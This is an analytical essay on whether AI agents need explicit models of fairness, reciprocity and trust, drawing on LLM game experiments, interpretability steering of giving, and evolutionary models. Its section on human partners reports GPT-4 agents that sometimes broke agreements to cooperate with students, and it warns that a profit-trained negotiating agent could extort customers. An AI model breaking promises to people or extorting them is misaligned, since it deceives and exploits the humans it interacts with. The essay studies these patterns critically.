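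Giving less also lowered the reasoning models' own earnings. When four copies of the same model played the public goods game ten times, each copy of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and each copy of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, and GPT-4o's contributions then fell.

Later evidence only partly supports Li and Shirado's finding. Affonso tested two models with reasoning switched on and off. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without reasoning and 26.5% with it, and the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time. These small differences don't directly contradict Li and Shirado, because most of Affonso's games were repeated, and repetition can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish reasoner.

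Jung and colleagues' 2026 results fit that explanation. Their small reasoning models, such as Qwen3 8B and Olmo 3 7B Think, gave too much weight to immediate payoffs and cooperated less reliably. A short reminder to maximise the total over all rounds made several of them reciprocate more. The reminder did not appeal to fairness, so it probably supplied a missing step in the reasoning, like the sentence added to the prompt in the GovSim fishing simulation. Reasoning seems to make models give less when their goal is their own immediate payoff, and there is no good evidence that it must do so when they have a different goal.

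### Looking for altruism inside a model

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the numbers that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, computes between reading a prompt and answering. In the dictator game, the model gave away 46.4% of the money with no persona, 49.1% when the prompt called it "a generous decision maker" and 22.1% when the prompt called it "selfish".

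At each layer, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers in which many signals overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few components, called features, from a very large set. Some features are active when the text concerns a recognisable topic or idea. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the model's state under the selfish prompt from its state under the generous prompt and looked for features that aligned with the difference. They repeated this with eight other pairs of prompts, using different amounts and synonyms, and kept the features that pointed the same way for every pair. The strongest 2,048 made up 0.024% of all the features.

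They then kept the generous prompt but replaced some of these features' values with values recorded under the selfish prompt. Replacing the features that mattered most lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for an equally large random set of the remaining candidates. The features that mattered most were also more active on reasoning problems than on tasks about sentiment and stereotypes.

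For a more general test, they combined the selected features into one direction f for each layer and added it to the model's state h under a prompt with no persona:

$$h' = h + \alpha f$$

A positive α moved giving in the dictator game towards an equal split, and a negative α moved it towards zero. The same direction also worked in games that weren't used to find it. As the investor in a trust game, the model normally sent 16.4% of its money, but it sent 43.2% with α = 1 and 2.8% with α = −1. Contributions to a public good moved the same way. Answers to three numerical puzzles unrelated to sharing hardly changed, so the intervention doesn't simply make the model write larger numbers.

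This is strong evidence that the model uses some of the same internal mechanisms across several social games, and that these mechanisms affect its choices. It is less clear whether they amount to a notion of altruism. Zhang and colleagues found the direction by contrasting the words "generous" and "selfish", so it may represent the character that the model is playing. The model would still have a notion of altruism in the sense of an internal variable for generous conduct, but that doesn't mean it cares about the recipient.

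The direction may also be closer to fairness than to altruism. A positive α raised the smallest offer the model would accept in the ultimatum game, which fits inequity aversion better because an altruist has no reason to demand more. The generous persona gave only 49.1%, so the direction came largely from the contrast between an equal split and a selfish one.

### A moral notion, an imitation or a response to wording

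One explanation for all this behavior is that models have learned a moral notion from human writing and post-training, and apply it to whatever game they play. The transfer between games in Llama 3.1 8B supports this, as does the rise in cooperation in all nine models when MoralSim added a contract or a harm. The strongest evidence against it is payoff scaling. Multiplying every penalty by the same number doesn't change anyone's claim to fair treatment, yet Grok 4.20's cooperation ranged from 27% to 91% as the multiplier varied.

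Models may instead imitate published experiments, which describe these games and their usual results at length. GPT-4.1's human-like expectations about trust fit this account. DeepSeek-R1's gifts fit it only partly. Their average, 27.6%, is almost exactly the human average, but their standard deviation was only 4.2 percentage points, whereas many people give nothing and others give half. Most models give about half, so they don't reproduce even the human average. In Teo's public goods games, the contributions of Qwen 2.5 models stayed flat or rose over ten rounds, although the decline in human contributions is one of the best-known results in the literature. Models could still be imitating what people write about how one *should* divide money, which would be hard to distinguish from having learned a moral notion.

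Another possibility is that models have no general disposition and respond to the wording of each prompt. The difference between "BTC" and "Bitcoin", the effect of asking about feelings and the reversed personas all support this. The paraphrases in MoralSim and Claude 3 Haiku's consistent equal splits are evidence against a simple version of this view. The experiment on Llama is more direct evidence against it, because giving changed while the prompt stayed the same. Wording may still determine when a model uses the features that Zhang and colleagues found.

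The evidence best fits a mixture, in which models have learned reusable notions of equal and generous division but apply them unreliably. A dictator game in which the recipient gets 4 for each 1 given would help identify which notion a model is using. With 100 to divide, a model that equalizes final payoffs should give 20, because both players then have 80. One that has learned to split the sum in half should give 50, and an altruistic one that weights the recipient's payoff at more than 1/4 of its own should give everything. Zhang and colleagues ran this version and found that a positive α raised giving, but all three motives can produce a rise, depending on how much the model gave initially. The amounts could identify a motive only if they held up across new wordings and payoff scales.

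## Whether these notions have to be modelled explicitly

Hughes and colleagues wrote guilt and envy into their agents' rewards. Nobody wrote a term for generosity into Llama 3.1 8B, but Zhang and colleagues found an internal signal that they could adjust to change how much the model gave. A designer who can get decent conduct from training on human writing or from repeated play may see no need for explicit terms. Whether that is right depends on which of four separate claims "modelling a notion explicitly" refers to.

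The strongest claim is that the notion must be in the agent's objective, as inequity aversion is. A designer could instead put it in the agent's rules, as Morri and colleagues did with the switch between helping and retaliating. It could also be in the agent's model of others. The Bayesian Reciprocator, for example, needs a model of how an altruist or a selfish player would act. Or the notion might appear only in the tests that people apply to the agent, such as the equality measure of Perolat and colleagues.

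Someone can accept that tests need an explicit notion of fairness or reciprocity and still deny that agents' objectives do. LOLA agents pursue only their own payoff, and no rule tells them to reciprocate. But Foerster and colleagues needed a definition of tit for tat to compare the behaviour with before they could report that the agents had learned something like it. Total payoff would not have been enough, because it doesn't show who gave what. It therefore seems hard to deny that a claim that fairness will emerge needs an explicit test of fairness. The dispute is about whether objectives, rules and models of others need explicit notions too.

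### The case for writing them in

The argument for explicit modelling starts from the premise that self-interested learners often fail to cooperate, or cooperate on lopsided terms. Independent learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end in mutual defection, and the more sophisticated DUOS trained its partner to give while seldom giving back. Cooperation can also fail in evolutionary models. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024) considers direct and indirect reciprocity alongside generalized reciprocity, in which someone who has received help passes it on to a third party. All three kinds can sustain cooperation when agents interact often enough, but agents don't necessarily learn to use them. When agents mainly imitated one another, generalized reciprocity often led to defection even in favourable conditions. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson,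 Bernhard and colleagues (2024) found that repeated interaction did not reliably support cooperation once their models included "ambiguous reciprocity", a class of strategies that earlier models had generally ignored.

These failures depend partly on how the agents learn. In the same 2024 study of reciprocity, agents that explored new strategies reached stable cooperation through direct reciprocity. Wolfe and Plotkin got a similar result by letting agents learn at different speeds. Moral terms can also fail, as when inequity-averse agents in Clean Up stopped eating. Selfish learning is unreliable, but a designer still needs evidence that a particular moral term would do better.

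The next premise is that repeated play allows many equilibria, most of them unfair. For example, two patient, selfish agents can settle on an equilibrium where one averages 0.5 per round and the other 2.5. But this only supports giving agents some way to choose between equilibria. Selfish agents that share a convention of equal turns don't need a fairness term in their utility, and Binmore's theory of fairness relies on this. A fairness term may not solve the problem either, since two inequity-averse agents can get stuck in mutual refusal. *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment* (Hetzer and Sornette, 2013) found that agents in public goods games converged on either defection or coordination, depending on whether selfish or other-regarding preferences predominated.

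The last premise is that people can inspect and adjust a named term. An engineer can read the value of β, the weight on the penalty for being ahead, but its effect also depends on how the penalties add up over time. Training an agent on a term also doesn't guarantee that the agent acquires it. The utilitarian language model of Tennant and colleagues learned to cooperate instead of maximising the total payoff. Still, its failure was easy to recognise because the researchers had written down what it was supposed to maximise.

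Other agents may be able to inspect the term too. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The Evolution of Morality and the Role of Commitment*, argue that unselfish behaviour often lowers an individual's fitness, while being *committed* to it raises fitness because the commitment changes how others act. In the trust game, an investor sends nothing to a trustee known to be selfish, but sends the 1 to a trustee known to be committed to returning half of the 3. The committed trustee gives up 1.5 by returning the money, but still ends with 1.5 instead of nothing. This works only if the investor can recognise the commitment, which would be easy if others could read the trustee's objective.

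Commitment doesn't always make outcomes fairer, though. In the ultimatum game, a selfish proposer will offer 5 out of 10 to a responder who is committed to rejecting anything less, but will also offer 8 to one who is committed to rejecting anything below 8. Akdeniz and van Veelen accept that commitments can evolve even when they hurt the common good. A visible objective helps make an agent credible, but people still have to judge whether the objective is good.

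### A model that leaves out trust

Benjamin Kuipers, an AI researcher, gives a different reason for explicit modelling, which is that leaving these notions out of a model can do harm. *Trust and Cooperation* (Kuipers, 2022) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to others because one expects good intentions or behaviour from them. Trust lets people cooperate, and cooperation produces resources that a society needs to meet threats such as climate change.

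Kuipers accepts that every decision-maker relies on simplified models. An astronomer, for example, can treat the Earth as a single point when calculating its orbit. The danger is leaving out something important without suspecting it. If the utility in a game model takes no account of trust or the welfare of society, maximising it means exploiting a partner's vulnerability whenever that increases utility. The model's recommendations may be good most of the time, so its users become confident in it. As more agents follow its recommendations to exploit others, people become less willing to trust, and cooperation declines.

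Kuipers uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each prisoner serves 1 year if both stay silent and 3 years if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer goes free and the other serves 4 years. Under the standard analysis, each prisoner should betray the other, so together they serve 6 years, the highest total of the four outcomes.

A game theorist would reply that the game is badly chosen. If the players meet again, the repeated game includes the loss from a partner who stops cooperating, and a patient selfish agent takes that loss into account. Kuipers agrees that well-formulated game models are valuable. But repetition accounts for only the exploiter's own share of the loss. Suppose A exploits B, and B then stops giving to C and D as well. Each missing gift would have been worth 3 to C or D, and A's payoff includes none of that loss, however patient A is.

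That seems to me the strongest part of the argument, though it doesn't determine where in the design trust should be handled. A designer could penalise exploitation in the objective, forbid it by a rule, or test for it before release. Adding a different moral term might not help. An inequity-averse agent, for example, can also damage trust, because its formula compares payoffs and ignores promises.

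### The case for letting them emerge

The case against modelling reciprocity and fairness explicitly starts from the premise that they can arise from repeated play, reputation or human data without anyone writing them in. Earlier sections gave examples of each, but designers usually supplied something important, such as partners that already rewarded good conduct.

Evolutionary economics offers further evidence that fairness can emerge, but this evidence doesn't really favour leaving objectives selfish. In the models that Alger (2023) reviews in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, individuals inherit preferences that determine their behaviour, which in turn determines how well they reproduce. *Evolution of fairness in the divide-a-lottery game* uses this approach to show that fairness can evolve. The unselfish preference that evolves in such models is a term in the agent's objective, so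 the models are also evidence that having fairness in the objective can be an advantage.

Repeated play also leaves much of human morality unexplained. People sometimes help strangers they will never meet again. A common explanation is that one-off encounters were too rare in our past for evolution to make us treat them differently. Akdeniz and van Veelen reply that an individual could do better by refusing in the first round and cooperating only if a second followed. They add that people can tell quite accurately whether a game is likely to continue. Even friends who meet daily may only rarely have a chance to do each other a large favour. If the chance of a return favour of that size is 20%, a selfish agent in the giving game is better off not giving, because the threshold there is 1/3.

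Where reciprocity does emerge, the result may still be unfair. In *Competition among cooperators*, Danielson (2002) started from the idea that people care more about opponents who seem altruistic. Many preferences of this kind can survive evolution, and Danielson used agent-based simulations to study how they compete. Reciprocity was necessary for the best level of cooperation but did not guarantee it. Some populations raced to what Danielson calls the "moral high ground", and others went through unstable cycles of changing preferences. When Danielson implemented reciprocal mechanisms, hierarchies formed in which some agents exploited fellow cooperators. Similarly, an extortioner in the giving game returns most gifts but still earns more than its partner.

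A later simulation, *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, produced hierarchies in a different way. Its agents fight for rank, contribute to a public good and can internalise a norm, meaning that they come to value it for its own sake. When differences in rank were unlimited, a few agents reached the top and exploited the rest, and none internalised the norm. Limiting those differences led many agents to internalise it and a large share to cooperate, even though some inequality in rank remained. The outcome therefore depended on a constraint that the modellers had set.

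### Four moral types in a hunter-gatherer world

*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses language-model agents to study which moral dispositions survive. The agents, run on GPT-5-mini, live in a text-based world where they gather plants, hunt animals, share food, talk, rob and fight. A prompt assigns each agent a moral type. Selfish agents care only about themselves, and kin-focused agents also care about relatives. Reciprocal agents care about those who show similar concern for others, and universal agents care about everybody. Children inherit their parents' type.

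Each run began with two agents of each type. The table gives the number of runs in which a type still had living members at step 80.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to coordinate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

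Across all 20 runs, universal agents survived in 12, reciprocal agents in 10, kin-focused agents in 8 and selfish agents in 4. Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival and describe selfish agents as strongly disfavoured in every setting, but selfish agents survived as often as reciprocal ones in the first setting. Kin-focused agents did best there, partly by accepting help from universal agents and spending the surplus on their own families, which few people would call fair.

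Zhou and colleagues also argue that universal agents have an advantage when judging others takes a lot of effort, because they help everyone and so never exclude an ally by mistake. The runs with hidden types fit this explanation. They also cite the runs with less time to coordinate as support, but reciprocal agents survived in three of those four runs and universal agents in only two, which doesn't fit the explanation. With four runs per setting, such differences could easily be due to chance.

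Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts already contained the moral types. The simulation therefore gives some evidence about which explicit dispositions survive, but not about whether agents without them would become moral. The results are more encouraging for testing an agent's type, since GPT-5 could infer it from behaviour with an average accuracy of 89%, although it was choosing among four known types.

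### Contested and exploitable formulas

Another argument against explicit modelling is that a formula fixes one contested view of fairness, when even the four bargaining rules disagree about how to divide a single gain. But leaving fairness to emerge also produces a particular view. Among selfish learners, it will tend to reflect who could hold out longest. In a language model, it will reflect whose writing and approval the developer used to train it. People can at least see a written formula and argue about it. A designer can also write down several acceptable standards, as Stastny and colleagues did for their norm-adaptive agents. I think the argument is a good reason not to put the same formula into every agent, but a weaker reason to avoid formulas altogether.

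Others may also exploit a formula they know. Suppose A is inequity-averse and B hides its earnings so that it always looks at least 4 poorer than A. Giving lowers A's payoff by 1 and narrows the apparent gap by 4, so with β above 1/4, A gives in every round, although B never gives anything back.

Keeping the formula secret offers limited protection, because a partner can learn it by trying different actions. Agents without a formula can also be exploited, as DUOS's partners were. An agent that helps only under certain conditions can benefit when others know its formula. For example, an inequity-averse responder gets a better offer from a selfish proposer who knows its α, the weight it puts on getting less than the other player, than from one who wrongly believes it will accept anything. Disclosure is much more dangerous for an unconditional altruist, or for an agent whose condition is easy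 to fake.

### Telling the motives apart

Claims about emergence usually rest on behaviour, and the same behaviour can have several causes. Two agents that give to each other round after round could be altruists, inequity-averse agents, Kantian agents of the *homo moralis* kind or agents playing tit for tat. The table shows what each type would do in five situations. The altruist's weight *a*, the Kantian's κ and the inequity-averse agent's β are all 1/2, and the inequity-averse agent's α can have any value. The inequity-averse agent compares running totals and considers one round at a time.

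| Motive or strategy | Partner always gives | Partner never gives | Partner has just retaliated for the agent's own mistake | Partner gives but began 4 richer | Partner refuses, and a gift made alone is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | gives | gives | gives | gives | refuses |
| Inequity aversion | gives | refuses | gives | refuses until level | refuses |
| Kantian morality | gives | gives | gives | gives | gives |
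| Tit for tat | gives | refuses | refuses | gives | refuses |

A partner that never gives separates altruists and Kantians, which keep giving, from inequity-averse agents and tit for tat, which refuse.

An observer can distinguish inequity aversion from tit for tat by making the partner richer. If the partner starts 4 ahead and gives, an inequity-averse agent can refuse to give, which leaves both with 3, or give, which leaves it with 2 and the partner with 6. It therefore refuses once and then starts giving, whereas a tit-for-tat agent returns the gift regardless of wealth.

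These two also lead to different behaviour after a mistake. Suppose the agent refuses by accident, which leaves it with 3 and its partner with −1, and the partner retaliates by refusing once. An inequity-averse agent gives during the retaliation, because this brings both totals to 2, and then keeps giving. An agent playing tit for tat also gives in that round, because its partner gave in the round before, but it then answers the retaliation with another refusal, and the cycle of retaliation continues.

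Separating altruists from Kantians requires a change to the game. Suppose a gift reaches the partner only if both agents give, and the partner refuses to give. An agent that gives alone loses 1 and helps nobody, so the altruist does not give. The Kantian also considers what would happen if both gave, and values giving at 3κ − 1, which is 0.5 here, so it gives even though its gift will be lost.

Reciprocity held as a motive looks the same as reciprocity for gain in most rounds, but an announced last round can separate the two.

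Each of these tests works better at some weights than at others. An altruist with *a* = 0.3 refuses to give to a non-giver, just as an inequity-averse agent does, so the observer should first check that the agent gives to a giver when it has nothing to gain later. Real agents may also combine motives.

People also respond to whether others *would* have helped them, over and above what those others did. Akdeniz and van Veelen call this "hypothetical reciprocity". If B has never had a chance to help A, their history gives tit for tat nothing to respond to, so A has to predict what B would have done. This is a good argument for giving A a model of B, at least if A should treat a partner who had no chance to help differently from a selfish one. A designer doesn't have to write that model as a list of types, but anyone checking A's judgement will need to know what A believes about B.

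### When the partner is a person

People may apply different standards to an artificial agent than to another person. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes the "machine penalty" as a recurrent finding that people often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial. This also happens outside the laboratory, where human drivers are more likely to deny the right of way to autonomous vehicles than to other people.

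In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent's character affects this penalty. In their experiment, 1,152 students in China each played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner every round. Each player got 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator 10. Each partner sent two messages before choosing. Some students played against other students and the rest against GPT-4, and half of the groups knew which kind of partner they had.

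The machine partners differed only in a short description of their character. The cooperative agent aimed to maximise both players' payoffs and the selfish one only its own. The fair agent, like the selfish one, aimed mainly at its own payoff, but was told to care about fairness and about its partner. No prompt included instructions on when to cooperate or whether to keep a promise.

Students who knew what they were playing against did not cooperate significantly more or less with fair agents than with humans (the gap was about 0.11 standard deviations). They cooperated 0.52 standard deviations less with cooperative agents than with humans, and 0.97 less with selfish ones. When students knew only that a partner might be a person or a machine, these two gaps shrank to 0.19 and 0.46, and students again cooperated about as much with fair agents as with humans.

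The most surprising result is that many students defected against cooperative agents. In this game, defecting gains 10 points against a cooperator and 30 against a defector, so a reliably cooperative partner removes most of the reason to defect. One possible explanation is that points are of no use to a machine. When a player defects against a cooperative human, the player gains 10 points and the human loses 60, so an altruist who values the human's points at more than 1/6 of their own will cooperate. The same altruist has little reason to spare a machine that loss. This would explain a penalty for machines without assuming prejudice against them, but it can't explain why the fair agents didn't incur it.

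Wang and colleagues think the fair agents succeeded because they behaved more like people, who cooperate but stop when they expect others not to cooperate. These agents occasionally broke an agreement to cooperate, which human annotators attributed mainly to a dislike of risk or inequality. Human cooperation was highest with agents that broke promises occasionally and lowest with those that did so often. But this pattern comes from comparing three kinds of agent, which also sent different messages. Students made agreements with fair agents more often than with any other partner, so persuasion could explain part of the difference. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a cooperative agent would do better if it were made to break promises.

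Students' expectations of one another best predicted their cooperation and were highest among students paired with fair agents. The fair agents seem to have made cooperation look normal. Even so, students broke promises to machines more often than promises to people.

Later experiments suggest that the penalty depends on the setting. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a chatbot, and cooperation rose from 49% to 84% when the two exchanged messages once before the game. When the partners could talk, people cooperated no less with the chatbot than with a human. Still, participants often defected against a chatbot that had opened cooperatively. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that in groups with anonymous, aggregate feedback, cooperation was predicted by the group's behaviour rather than the partner's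 label.

Unconditional altruism is a poor objective for an agent that acts on an owner's behalf, because some people will take what it offers without returning it. Conditional cooperation looks better, especially if the agent can explain itself before the game. It could avoid breaking promises by saying in advance that it will cooperate only with someone who makes the same commitment, although none of these experiments tested such an agent. The Chinese experiment achieved its result with a few sentences of ordinary language rather than a fairness formula, but those sentences still put fairness explicitly into the agent's instructions.

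People may not feel that they owe anything to an agent that reciprocates. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* distinguishes between a machine responding to what a person did and that person seeing the response as a social obligation. Rewards and punishments can reduce the bias against machines, but they may work only by making cooperation in people's interest. Training an agent only on profit also carries a risk. The 2016 experiment on extortion suggests that people resist it less when they know they are playing a computer, so a company that trains a negotiating agent this way could end up with an extortioner and mistake its sales figures for success. The company would have to measure how the agent divides the gain with customers to detect this.
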